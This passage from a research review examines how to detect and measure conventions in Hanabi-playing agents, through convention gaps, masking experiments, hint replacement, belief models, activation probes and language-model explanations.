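People's gap had a similar peak (+39.2), but it was larger than level 5's in the opening (+18.3) and in every block from turn 40 onwards.

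### Indirect reference and the finesse

People and OBL agents differ most when a hint about one card leads the partner to play a different card, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference. Experienced human players have one such convention, the finesse, in which the card to play is in an agreed position.

For example, suppose every stack has reached 1. Bob's oldest card is a green 3 and his newest is a green 2. Alice hints 3, which touches only the oldest card. No 3 is playable yet, so Bob wonders why she hinted it. If they have agreed that such a hint means the missing 2 is in the newest position, he plays his newest card, even though no hint has touched it. He can then play the 3 on a later turn.

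A colour hint can't give the same guarantee. A green hint would touch the green 2 as well as the 3, so any untouched card that Bob plays can't be green. He has to rely on an agreement about which position an otherwise unrelated hint refers to.

| Card played right after a hint touched a different card | Share of plays, people | Gap, people | Share of plays, level 5 | Gap, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
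| The hint named a colour | 2.64% | +61.3 | 0.28% | +13.7 |
| The hint named a number | 1.33% | +41.1 | 0.19% | +10.3 |

The interval for people's gap after colour hints is 54.4 to 66.0. In 193 of those 238 plays, no hint had ever touched the card played. Based on literal information alone, these untouched cards had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 played few untouched cards after colour hints, and its gap on those plays was +6.1.

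The difference could have arisen because people and agents played different kinds of cards in this situation, so Fukushima and Puphal compared only cards whose colour the player already knew. The gap was still +50.5 percentage points for people and +26.3 for level 5. But when untouched cards did not follow a hint to another card, people's gap was only about 5 percentage points larger than level 5's, and the interval for that difference included zero.

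The researchers suggest that OBL may lack the finesse because each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. Level 1 uses hints to identify the cards that the hints touch. If its hints about one card rarely correlate with whether another card is playable, the next level has almost no pattern to learn from. The gap for indirect reference stays low at every level, so a few more levels would probably not be enough. But if the starting policy already used finesses, the next level's belief model could learn them like any other habit. The obstacle may therefore be the random starting policy rather than building one level on another.

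### A community that teaches its conventions

The hanab.live community teaches its own conventions, including the finesse, so the human results don't describe casual players. People with only one recorded game together, and at most two recorded games each, still had a gap of +22.1, as one would expect if they had learned the same system before they met.

The website also hosts programs that follow the community's conventions. Fukushima and colleagues removed games with known programs, then plays from 29 other suspicious accounts, such as pairs with identical timing. Removing only the known programs would have raised the gap from +26.2 to +27.5. The records can't rule out outside information, such as chat or a partner's hesitation, so the third condition of the proof may not hold exactly.

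Fukushima and Puphal repeated their analysis on 1,858 other games from the same website, which different researchers had collected. The pattern across categories was very similar (a correlation of 0.97), so it doesn't depend on one set of games. The gap for indirect reference after colour hints was +48.9. But the second set included only games in which the team scored at least 13 and did not lose its third life, and this selection tends to raise the gap. The games also came from the same community, so they are not evidence about people who never learned these conventions.

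The researchers also trained a network to imitate moves from the second set of games. After a colour hint touched its newest card, the network's immediate plays had a gap of +59.9, but its gap for indirect reference after colour hints was −5.7. They conclude that imitation preserved the common convention and lost the rare one. But the network could not play coherently with a copy of itself, so they measured it with a level 5 partner. Level 5 rarely hints at one card to get another played, so even a perfect imitation of a person who expects finesses would often fail with it. The result for indirect reference therefore can't distinguish a network that failed to learn the finesse from one that learned it but played with a partner that rarely uses it.

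### What is missing for SAD and other self-play agents

Neither study measured the convention gap of SAD, BAD or any other agent trained by ordinary self-play. The OBL results may not apply to those agents, because their conventions don't have to develop from sensible literal hints the way OBL's do.

SAD's gap is probably large, since its agents play many cards blind and still score about 24. But even an exact figure would not show how arbitrary its codes are, because a sensible signal and an arbitrary one can produce the same gap if both partners use it correctly. Level 4 OBL agents have a gap of +19.9, yet they score almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own, while SAD agents do not.

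The breakdown by situation would probably differ between agents too. OBL agents rarely use indirect reference, but BAD plays its newest card after most red or yellow hints, whether or not the hint touches that card. One agent trained with Other-Play treats every colour hint as a request to play the fifth card. OBL's lack of a finesse is therefore not a limit on trained agents in general.

The calculation needs only game records, so researchers could apply it to the public SAD agents. If an agent used red to mean "play your second card", the second cards it plays after a red hint that touched only other cards should fail much less often than literal information predicts. This advantage should be smaller or absent after a blue hint that touched the same positions, unless blue also had that meaning.

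## Blocking a convention to see whether the policy depends on it

Fukushima and Puphal stopped trained agents from making certain plays and measured how far the score fell, a method they call masking. This measures how much an agent depends on those plays, which the convention gap doesn't show. An agent with a large gap might lose very little without the plays that produce it if it can get the same cards played some other way.

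### How a mask works

Most of the experiments use a single OBL level 5 network playing with a copy of itself. The researchers first choose a target, such as playing a card right after a colour hint touched it. On each turn, the program then does the following:

1. The network estimates the value of every legal move, as usual.
2. If the move with the highest estimate is not a target play, the program carries it out.
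3. If it is a target play, the program forbids it and carries out the best of the remaining moves, using the same estimates. It does not run the network again.
4. The game continues, and the networks' memories follow what actually happened.

For example, suppose Alice hints red, and the hint touches only Bob's newest card. Bob's network predicts 9.2 more points if he plays that card, 8.9 if he discards his oldest card and 8.7 if he hints blue (these figures are invented). The mask blocks the play, so Bob discards his oldest card.

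The researchers used the same 1,000 decks with and without each mask and compared the scores deck by deck, so a lucky set of deals can't explain the difference. To check the program itself, they also ran it with no mask active, and it reproduced all 1,000 original games move for move.

### Random blocks as a control

Blocking any common play will probably lower the score, whether or not the play depends on a convention. Bob misses a chance to play a card, and he may instead use up a hint token or discard a useful card.

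To measure this general disruption, Fukushima and Puphal also ran random masks, which block plays with a fixed probability regardless of the card or hint. They chose the probabilities so that the random masks would block plays as often as the targeted masks did. The most active random mask blocked 3.76 plays per game, roughly one in seven, and lowered the score by 0.27 points. Two others blocked 0.61 and 0.24 plays per game. The researchers interpolated linearly between these results to estimate how many points random blocking would lose at other rates. They subtracted that estimate from the points lost under a targeted mask and called the remainder the "excess cost".

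As a check, they blocked three categories of play with little or no convention gap. Two of these contained only cards whose colour and rank the player already knew. Blocking them lowered the score by 0.00 to 0.09 points less than random blocking did, so the estimates seem accurate to about a tenth of a point.

### Blocking replies to colour hints

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards that the agent plays immediately after a colour hint touches them. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked these plays for both players, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, a loss of 2.03 points (95% interval 1.81 to 2.25).

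No matching random mask is reported for this experiment. Level 5 makes about ten such plays per game. If each random block lowers the score by as much as it did under the most active random mask, ten of them would lower it by roughly 0.7 points. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from blocking replies to colour hints.

Many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. When the mask stops Bob from playing his newest card, he discards and Alice takes her turn. Bob's network still retains the red hint, but the hint is no longer Alice's last action, so the mask doesn't apply and Bob can play the card. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, and their gap rose from +6.4 to +17.5 percentage points without any increase in failures.

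The change is clearest for cards that the player knew only by colour and held for exactly one turn before playing, which rose from 1.5% to 16.7% of plays. Their gap was about +53 points, close to the +55 for immediate plays of colour-only cards in the original games. The hint had kept its meaning, and the team seems to have scored lower mainly because of the delay.

Fukushima and Puphal then blocked this route too by forbidding the agents to play any card that only colour hints had touched. The loss rose to 5.77 points (5.49 to 6.04), and the overall gap fell to +3.5. Discards made up 40% of the replacement moves. The agents also relied more on cards they had fully identified, which rose from 35.6% to 60.0% of plays. Not all of the 5.77 points can be attributed to the convention, because this mask also blocks some literal plays. For example, a player who knows only that a card is red can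 safely play it if every unseen red card would be playable.

The researchers also blocked immediate replies to colour hints for one player only. The team lost 0.92 points, so a player who alone stops answering colour hints immediately hurts the team, as Lewis's fourth condition requires. The blocked player's gap fell from +22.0 to +15.5, while the partner's barely moved, from +20.6 to +20.1.

At level 2, blocking immediate replies for both players lowered the score by 1.21 points. Compared with level 5, fewer of the blocked plays were made on later turns, and cards with only a colour hint that had been held for one turn made up just 2.5% of plays. Level 2 depends less on the immediate reply than level 5 does, but it is also less able to act on a colour hint after a delay.

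### One category at a time, then eight together

Fukushima and Puphal also masked eight of the finer categories they had found by sorting plays according to context. They chose the eight that contributed most to level 5's gap, leaving out any with less than 1% of plays.

The largest of the eight categories made up 12.6% of plays, had a gap of +57 points and supplied about a third of the overall gap. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points. Random blocking at the same rate lowered the score by 0.27, so the excess loss was only 0.12, with an interval from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.01. Blocking the second-largest category lowered the score by 0.36, an excess loss of 0.09. The other six each had an excess loss of 0.02 or less, including the one whose removal had seemed to help the team until a replication halved the estimate.

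The costs were much higher when the researchers blocked several categories at once.

| Categories blocked | Cost together (points) | Sum of their separate costs (points) | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +21.3 |
| Largest | 0.39 | 0.39 | +18.9 |
| Largest two | 1.11 | 0.75 | +15.9 |
| Largest four | 1.27 | 0.83 | +15.9 |
| Largest six | 1.71 | 0.74 | +14.7 |
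| All eight | 1.84 | 0.77 | +14.3 |

Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.08 points more than the separate blocks did in total, before rounding (interval 0.72 to 1.47). Fukushima and Puphal attribute this to rerouting. When the program blocks one category, the agents can still get many of the same cards played through others, but a joint mask closes several of these routes at once. Even the mask on all eight left one route partly open, as colour-only cards held for a turn reached 16.3% of plays under it, and two thirds of the gap remained.

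General disruption could also explain part of the difference. A random mask that intervened as often as the joint mask would lower the score by about 1.03 points, leaving an excess loss of 0.81 (0.44 to 1.19). But the experiment didn't include a random mask at that rate, so this estimate assumes that the loss grows linearly with the number of interventions. The comparison in the table avoids that assumption, but it doesn't rule out that many random blocks together also lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Running a random mask at the higher rate would test this.

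### The most visible convention may not be the hardest to replace

The masks are evidence that a policy does not always depend most on the conventions that stand out most in a chart or contribute most to the gap. Blocking only the largest category reduced performance barely more than general disruption would, so a researcher who ran only that test might dismiss the category as an artefact. But blocking it together with the second-largest category reduced performance almost three times as much as blocking it alone.

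Part of the problem is that a convention can span more than one category. Level 5's rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable applies to new and old cards, and to immediate and delayed plays. The sorting method divides these cases among several categories, so masking one leaves most of the rule in place.

Fukushima and Puphal recommend blocking groups of categories and comparing the cost with a matched random control. To choose the groups, a researcher could block one category, see which other plays become more common, and block those as well in the next test. Fukushima and Puphal suspect that the same problem affects other interpretability methods that rank parts of a policy by what an observer can measure.

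Masking can't measure the value of a convention the agent hardly ever uses. The researchers could not test indirect reference, where a player hints at one card to get another played, because Level 5 uses it too rarely.

### Networks that cannot adapt

A mask leads both networks into positions that were rare in training. Alice's network has learned that Bob normally plays a card after a colour hint. When the program makes him discard instead, her network may treat the discard as information about the cards, although Bob didn't choose it freely. Neither network can learn a better response, because the researchers do not retrain them.

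Fukushima and Puphal therefore treat the drops in score as upper limits on what the agents would lose if they could retrain under the same ban. Scores from other agents suggest that retraining could make a large difference. Level 5 averages 18.33 points when it may not play colour-only cards, less than the 21.09 of level 1, which mostly plays cards it can identify literally. Agents trained with Other-Play average about 24 while using number hints to ask for plays, so a retrained pair could probably recover most of the 5.77 points by switching to number hints too.

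The large cost therefore shows that this network depends on its colour convention, but not that good play requires one.

### Replacing a hint

Masking shows what happens when Bob can't make a certain reply, but not whether Alice's hint was the reason he wanted to make it. He might have played the same card whatever she hinted. In that case, blocking the play would still cost points, although he wasn't listening to her at all. A researcher can test this by changing the hint instead:

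1. Stop a recorded game just before Alice gives a hint, and make two copies of the position.
2. In one copy, let Alice give the hint she chose. In the other, make her give a different legal hint.
3. Compare Bob's next move in the two copies, along with his network's estimates for the other moves.
4. Repeat this in many positions.

In the constructed example of a false convention, substituting Alice's message would distinguish a Bob who obeys her from one who ignores her. Lowe and colleagues did this in their simple games, but the messages there had no fixed content. A Hanabi hint has to be true. If Bob's second card is red, the program can't make Alice hint that it is blue. Any other legal hint gives Bob different facts about his hand, so even a player who reads hints literally might reply differently.

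For codes that give colours different meanings, the researcher can avoid this problem by changing the card as well. Suppose the red and blue stacks are equally high, Bob can see the same ranks of red and blue cards elsewhere, and no hint so far has involved either colour. His second card is a red 3, and he has no other red or blue cards. In the second copy, the researcher swaps the red 3 for a blue 3 from the deck and has Alice hint blue. The hint touches the same position, and the card is equally risky to play given only what the hint literally says. If Bob plays the card after the red hint but discards another card after the blue one, he is treating the two colours as different signals.

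However, this swap can't reveal level 5's main convention, which treats all colours alike. To detect that convention, the researcher has to compare a colour hint with a number hint about the same card, and those two hints differ in literal content.

### A literal reader for comparison

Level 1 of OBL can serve as a baseline because it is trained to interpret past actions only literally. The researcher shows both versions of the game to level 1 and level 5 networks and compares how much each network's reply changes.

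In the earlier example, Bob has just drawn a red 3 and only the red stack needs a 3. From literal information alone, the card has a 25% chance of being playable after a red hint and a 20% chance after a hint of 3. Across many similar positions, the results might look like the invented figures below.

| Network in Bob's seat | Plays the card after a red hint | Plays the card after a hint of 3 | Difference |
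|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Level 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

Level 1's small difference is an estimate of how much the change in literal content matters. The other 53 points would be evidence that level 5 gives the red hint an extra meaning.

Fukushima and Puphal did not run this test, but their games between different levels are a rough version of it. When level 5 gives the hints, the gap on cards played straight after a colour hint is about +40 points for a partner that is a copy of level 5, but only +1.9 for a level 1 partner. Level 1 makes almost no use of what the choice of hint reveals. When level 1 gives the hints, level 2 misreads fewer of them than level 5 does, failing on 4.6% of these immediate plays compared with level 5's 13.3%. But changing the partner for a whole game also changes the positions that arise, whereas replacing one hint keeps everything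 before it the same.

Level 1 is an imperfect baseline because two agents can draw the same conclusion about a card and still make different moves. For example, level 1 may hold the card because it predicts a second hint, while level 5 predicts none. The researcher should therefore also calculate the exact risk after each hint, using only the hint's literal meaning.

The replacement hint may also be one level 5 would never give in that position, so Bob's network might react to it erratically. To reduce this risk, the researcher could use only hints that Alice's network rated almost as highly as the one it chose. Interventions on a network's internal activations have a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs, but replacing a hint doesn't require access to those activations.

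### Agents with planted conventions

When nobody knows an agent's conventions in advance, researchers can't check the results of masking or replacing a hint against a known answer. They could first test their methods on agents taught a specific convention, to see whether the methods find it.

Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, add human conventions to the moves an agent can choose. Each convention has one or more steps. A step becomes available when certain conditions hold, and a fixed rule turns it into an ordinary hint, play or discard. Once one agent has started a convention, the others may get a new move that continues it, which the researchers call "subscribing". The agents have no extra channel for announcing which convention they have started.

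Bredell and colleagues added these moves to agents trained with the Rainbow method. They report that training took much less time and that the agents reached higher final scores in games with three to five players. The agents also cooperated better with agents from other training runs, as one would expect if they had all learned from the same list.

These agents would make good test cases because a researcher can record each time they choose a convention step, give the detection method only the ordinary moves, and check its results against the record. The record may be incomplete, since an agent can also follow a convention by choosing the ordinary hint or play directly. Agents that can choose only convention steps would give a complete record, but they may reach positions where no step is available. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Bredell and colleagues found that including ordinary moves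 alongside convention steps reduced performance only slightly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, plant conventions with penalties during training. They apply the penalties to only one of the two agents, while its partner learns from the game's points alone. The targeted agent also has a small extra network, which takes in its observations and a measure of how well it is following the convention, and passes a signal to the main network. The researchers used two conventions:

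- **"5 Save".** The agent loses 1 point if its partner holds a 5 that no hint has touched and it gives a hint that names neither rank 5 nor the colour of such a 5.
- **"The Chop".** The agent loses 2 points if it discards any card other than the one the convention designates. It loses 1 point if it discards when hints have touched all its cards.

The experiments covered four learning methods with five seeds each. For "5 Save", the targeted agents followed the convention more closely than ordinary agents did, and their teams scored better than ordinary teams whose players also had separate networks. The results for "the Chop" were similar, though the advantage was smaller with one method, IPPO. Teams that shared one network between the players often scored about as well as the targeted teams. Agents trained with the penalties but without the extra network still learned the conventions but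 scored fewer points in the game.

Liu and colleagues take the high compliance as strong evidence that the agents adopted the intended convention as a team. But the penalties depend only on what the targeted agent does, not on how its partner responds. The agent can avoid the first penalty by not giving hints and the second by not discarding.

"5 Save" may not be a convention, if a convention must add meaning to a hint. A partner who learns that a card is a 5 already has a good reason to keep it. A method that looks for meaning beyond a hint's literal content could therefore correctly find none when the agent hints 5, though it might find some when the agent uses a colour hint for the same purpose.

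The convention gap would miss both planted conventions if they affected only discards, because it measures only plays. For "the Chop", a conditional action matrix should reveal the regular discard. A researcher could then block that discard and compare the drop in score with the drop from blocking discards at random. If the score drops no further, the discard may be a habit that the agent learned from its penalties but that its team doesn't need. Researchers can therefore also use planted agents to test whether a method distinguishes a convention from an artefact of training.

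### Checking the answer key

Calibration works only if the researcher knows what the designers planted. Liu and colleagues describe "the Chop" as a common Hanabi convention that often designates the newest unhinted card. But the H-Group, which publishes the system that the hanab.live community uses, defines the chop as the oldest unhinted card in both *The Beginner's Guide* and its *Summary / Cheat Sheet*.

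The difference may come from how people and programs order the cards in a hand. Liu and colleagues' penalty rule refers to the rightmost unhinted card. H-Group's *Level 4* also puts the chop on the right, because its players keep their oldest cards there. In most Hanabi research software, the last position holds the newest card, so copying "rightmost" without reversing the order would produce the opposite convention.

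BAD also discards its newest card by default, and *The Chop*, a guide to a different human system called Referential Sieve, places the chop in the slot where new cards enter. But if a researcher tested Liu and colleagues' agents for the H-Group's chop, they would seem to have failed to learn it, even if they had learned exactly what the penalties trained them to do.

The two versions of "5 Save" also differ. In H-Group's version, the hint must be of rank 5 (*The 5 Save*) and the card must be on the chop (*Save Clues*). Liu and colleagues' version also accepts a colour hint and applies to an unhinted 5 in any position.

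In the H-Group's system, if the 5 is one place away from the chop, a player can hint 5 to tell the partner to keep the card on the chop as well, even though the hint does not touch it. This would be a better convention to plant because the literal content of the hint gives the partner almost no reason to keep the chop card. A change in how the partner treats that card would therefore be much clearer evidence of an extra meaning.

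### Agents that should test near zero

A useful method must also find little or nothing in agents that have no conventions. Level 1 of OBL is the obvious agent to test this on, because its convention gap is small when it plays with a copy of itself and averages +1.2 percentage points across pairings of five separately trained networks. Its gaps on untouched cards are negative, so the overall result should be near zero, but the results for individual categories may not be.

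In the hint replacement test, a level 1 network compared with itself would always score exactly zero. The researcher can avoid this by using one of the five released level 1 networks as the literal reader and testing the other four against it. Their differences from the literal reader would show how much replies vary between training runs without any convention, and level 5 would have to differ from it by clearly more than that.

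The equivalent test for masking is to block level 1's immediate replies to colour hints, which should lower the score no more than blocking the same number of plays at random. Fukushima and Puphal report masks at levels 2, 4 and 5 but not at level 1.

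## Looking for conventions in beliefs and network activations

Researchers can find out how a signal affects play by masking a move or replacing a hint. They can also measure how much a partner could learn about the hidden cards from the signal. This measurement is easiest with BAD, which computes a belief about the cards after every move. Most agents don't compute one explicitly, so researchers have to estimate a belief from the agents' games or look for one in their network activations.

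### How much a partner can learn from an action

Foerster and colleagues compared three beliefs about the hidden cards while BAD played. Each belief assigns a probability to every card that a hand position might hold.

- **V0** uses the hints and the number of copies left of each card, and considers each position separately.
- **V1** also takes into account what the other positions probably hold.
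- **V2** is BAD's own belief, which adds what the players' choices of action reveal.

In a shortened form, for each position,

V1 ∝ (copies left − copies the other positions probably hold) × (1 if the hints allow the card, otherwise 0)

V2 ∝ (the same product) × L,

where L is how likely the past actions would have been if the position held that card. The program repeats the calculation because a change in one position affects the others. It also mixes 1% of V1 into V2 for stability, so V2 never gives a card less than a hundredth of the probability that V1 does.

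The researchers scored each belief by its cross-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the real card, averaged over many cards. The score is in bits, and lower is better. Suppose Bob's second card is a red 1, and literal information alone gives that card a 25% chance, for a score of 2 bits. If Alice's choice of hint raises the chance to 80%, the score falls to 0.32 bits, so her choice has added 1.68 bits of information. A misleading hint that lowered the chance to 10% would raise the score to 3.32 bits.

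V1 had a lower cross-entropy than V0, and V2 had a much lower one still. Foerster and colleagues put the effect at about 40% but describe it in two ways that are not equivalent. They write that V2 has 40% less uncertainty than literal information, and elsewhere that about 40% of the information comes from conventions. A card from a fresh deck starts with 4.57 bits of uncertainty. If literal information left 2 bits and the players' choice of actions reduced that to 1.2 (invented figures), the uncertainty would have fallen by 40%, but the choice of actions would have supplied only 0.8 of the 3.37 bits learned, or 24%. The researchers compared the uncertainty that remained, so the first description seems safer.

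These are also public beliefs, which leave out anything that only one player can see. Bob can see Alice's hand, so he starts with more literal information than V1 contains. The 40% figure therefore applies to an onlooker who can't see either hand, and it may be different for Bob.

An explicit belief also lets researchers follow information over several turns. David Wu, who studied BAD's games, was impressed by how it combined inferences about a card over time. BAD might first infer that its newest card was safe to discard, then rule out more possibilities as the card moved back through the hand, until only a couple remained.

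### Estimating a belief from recorded games

Foerster and colleagues also trained an agent that received V1 as an input but had no program for computing V2. It averaged 23.919 points, compared with BAD's 24.174. Its score is about three points higher than that of good literal play, so the agent was probably using conventions too, and using its network's memory to hold the information that V2 would have provided.

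For an agent like this, researchers can train a belief model to predict the hidden cards, as in off-belief learning, using recordings of the agent's own games. On games that the model hasn't seen, they then calculate

added information = log₂ P(real card, belief model) − log₂ P(real card, literal information)

and average it over many cards. Subtracting the literal belief removes what the player could have worked out from the rules. The remainder is what the partner's choices revealed. An imperfect belief model will usually make this figure too low, because it misses some of the patterns in the agent's play.

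The literal belief needs to be exact. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) treats a hand as a series of draws without replacement. Suppose Bob has two red cards, and two of the eight unseen red cards are 1s. The chance that both of his are 1s is 2/8 × 1/7, or 3.6%. To save computing time, the paper's agents use an approximation that in effect puts each card back before the next draw, which gives 6.3%. That may be good enough for playing the game, but a researcher who subtracted the approximate belief could mistake ordinary card counting for a convention.

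Fuchs and colleagues also describe Policy Belief Iteration, a method for bridge in which a network learns to predict a partner's hidden cards from the partner's bids. The method rewards bids that greatly reduce the partner's uncertainty. In bridge, the belief to subtract would be what players can infer from their own 13 cards before anyone bids.

Unlike the convention gap, added information covers cards that the agent never plays, so it could reveal a convention for protecting 5s. But it also includes information that never affects a move, and like the gap, it can be positive without a convention. Researchers should therefore also measure it for level 1 of off-belief learning to see how much information comes from helpful hints alone. These measurements show only that the information was available, so researchers still need to find out whether the partner's network uses it.

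### Probes, patches and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes a position, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Researchers commonly use three methods to look for meaning in these numbers.

A **linear probe** is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the newest card is playable, from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the property.

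**Activation patching** uses two runs of the same network on different inputs. The researcher copies some of the activations from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. If it does, those activations carry information that the output depends on. Copying all of them would reproduce the other run's move, so the researcher looks for a small part of the network whose activations are enough to produce that move.

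A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at when each feature is active. One feature might be active after red and yellow hints but not after others, which would suggest that the two colours share a meaning. This can help when they don't know in advance what code to look for.

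Bard and colleagues point out that training doesn't make agents encode conventions explicitly. Researchers are therefore more likely to find the effect of a rule like "red means newest", such as an internal estimate that the newest card is playable, than the rule itself stored in one place.

### Testing for a "play your newest card" signal

Suppose that a trained agent uses red hints to get its partner's newest card played, as BAD does, but has no explicit belief. A researcher could test whether the network in Bob's seat represents that card as playable:

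1. Collect positions in which literal information settles whether Bob's newest card is playable. Leave out turns that follow a red hint.
2. Train a linear probe on the network's activations in these positions to distinguish playable cards from unplayable ones.
3. Apply the probe to positions where a red hint has just touched only older cards, and the newest card has about a 30% chance of being playable on literal information.
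4. Do the same after blue hints, assuming that blue has no such meaning, in positions with the same literal chance.

The researcher can select positions for steps 3 and 4 with the exact risk calculation that Fukushima and Puphal use for played cards. When dividing the data, the researcher should keep each game in one subset.

A probe trained on positions after red hints could succeed by detecting that the last hint was red, which is part of the network's input. This probe has to learn to detect playable cards from other positions. If it also classifies a card as playable after a red hint, the network probably represents a card that a partner has signalled in much the same way as a card known to be playable.

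The results might look like these invented figures.

| What the probe learns from | Called playable after a red hint | Called playable after a blue hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 91% | 14% |
| Untrained network | 32% | 30% |
| Trained network, shuffled labels | 51% | 49% |
| Raw game record | 34% | 31% |

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still contain much of its input in scrambled form, so a probe may work well on it when the answer follows from the visible cards. The probe shouldn't be able to read the red code, which the network hasn't learned. Shuffling the "playable" and "unplayable" labels during the probe's training should also remove the difference between red and blue. If a difference remains, it comes from the probe or the choice of positions. The probe on the raw game record measures how much a simple classifier can work out without the network.

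The researcher next changes the activations, moving them along the probe's "playable" direction after a blue hint and in the opposite direction after a red hint, and lets the network choose a move. If the direction affects that choice, the change should make Bob play his newest card more often after the blue hint and less often after the red hint. It should not make him play his other cards more often. Changes of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

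### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the network never uses to choose a move. For example, the auxiliary task in the 2020 study of Other-Play encouraged networks to represent whether their own cards were playable, even if this didn't affect their moves. A probe would probably find this information easily, but only a change in the agents' play would show that they used it.

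The probe might also be detecting Bob's next move. Agents usually play cards that they know are playable, so knowing a card is playable and deciding to play it go together in the training positions. To separate them, the researcher can look at turns when Bob has something more urgent to do, such as protecting a 5 in Alice's hand. If the probe still detects "playable" after a red hint, it must be detecting more than a decision to play the card.

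A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may represent the card's playability in a way that a linear classifier can't read, or connect the red hint to the play without representing playability at all. Activation patching could help in the second case. The researcher could take two positions that differ only in swapped colours, copy activations from the red version into the blue one, and see which of them make Bob play the card.

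Changing activations, like masking moves, may put the network in a state unlike those it reached in training, so the researcher should start with small changes and check that the rest of the agent's play still makes sense.

No published study seems to have applied these methods to a Hanabi agent's conventions, or traced a convention through the parts of its network. Even for SAD, Hu and colleagues inferred the hidden codes only from its play.

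### A precedent from Sokoban

The nearest worked example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a neural network agent had learned to plan in Sokoban without being given a model of how its moves affect the board.

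The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each fact had five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could fill in the correct values once a game was over. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

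The probes were very simple. One kind read 32 activations for a single square and had only 160 weights, so it could do little to work out a plan by itself. Since most squares have the value "never", a probe that always predicted it could be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that weights the five values equally.

Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board. When the researchers drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some positions, the agent first represented a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that would. The researchers could also make the agent follow plans they chose by changing these representations, which is the best evidence that the agent uses the plans.

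A Hanabi study could follow the same steps, but it would be harder to know where in the network to look for each card. The Sokoban network's activations form an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look for each square. The memory networks usually used in Hanabi have no such layout, and a card's position in the hand changes as the player discards older ones.

A Hanabi code needs two agents, whereas a plan in Sokoban needs only one. Changing Bob's activations can show how he responds to a red hint, but not why Alice gives it. The researcher also has to test the network in Alice's seat, for example by making it represent Bob's newest card as playable when it isn't and checking whether it still hints red. If only the test on Bob succeeds, he may be responding to a pattern that Alice produces for some other reason.

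The walls of a Sokoban level limit which plans will work for any agent, but nothing in Hanabi makes red a better signal than blue, so another training run may produce a different code. The activations will also be arranged differently, so the researcher would need to train new probes for each run before comparing the runs. Bush and colleagues could show that a Sokoban agent can learn to plan by examining a single agent, but showing that a Hanabi agent's code is arbitrary would require more than one.

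### Language models that explain their moves

Language models can play Hanabi from a written description of the game and explain their moves in words. Reading these explanations seems to be a much easier way to learn their conventions, provided that the explanations match how the models play.

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected explanations from 14 models in five-player games. Whenever a model gave a hint, it had to write its reason and predict how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote its own interpretation. Another language model then scored how well these statements agreed.

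Receivers usually inferred the giver's reason more accurately than givers predicted the receiver's interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 out of 100 for interpretation and 68 for prediction. Across models, performance in the game correlated more strongly with interpretation scores (0.76) than with prediction scores (0.58).

These figures come from comparing statements with other statements, not with moves. Two players may both write that a hint identifies a 1, but that is the hint's literal content, so they need no convention to agree on it. Players can also agree about a hint and still play badly. Even DeepSeek-R1, which had the best average game score, scored only 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 of Hanabi's 25 points. The correlations may only reflect that more capable models are better at both tasks.

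A strange move may also be a mistake rather than part of a convention. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with several kinds of prompt. In one version, the game software listed which cards each player might be holding. In another, the models had to work this out and write notes for their next turn. Without the software's lists, average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track. But if a model plays the wrong card after a hint, researchers first have to check whether it remembered the hint correctly.

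The prompt can also change how a model plays. With a minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens. It discarded more often when the prompt included the lists and some strategy advice. Such a habit depends on both the model and the prompt, so researchers shouldn't assume it will persist under another prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that information in a prompt may not help. In ten runs of one five-player deal, removing the lists of possible cards from an earlier prompt raised Grok-3-mini's average score from 14.5 to 15.4. A player doesn't necessarily make good use of information just because it is in the prompt or a probe can detect it.

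### Whether the stated convention predicts the move

The cat-or-dog game allows a more direct comparison, because Alice's lamp has no literal meaning. When Hayler and colleagues had language models play it, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code, but that "on" usually meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was "on" for dog. Each model's explanation matched its move, and the pair lost 10 points.

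A convention should also predict what a player does in other situations. If "on" means cat, Alice should leave the lamp off when she sees a dog. The researchers prompted each model 100 times in the same situation and counted its moves. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from the lamp. A model could do this and still give a sensible explanation every time, if it wrote that "on" meant cat when it saw a cat and dog when it saw a dog.

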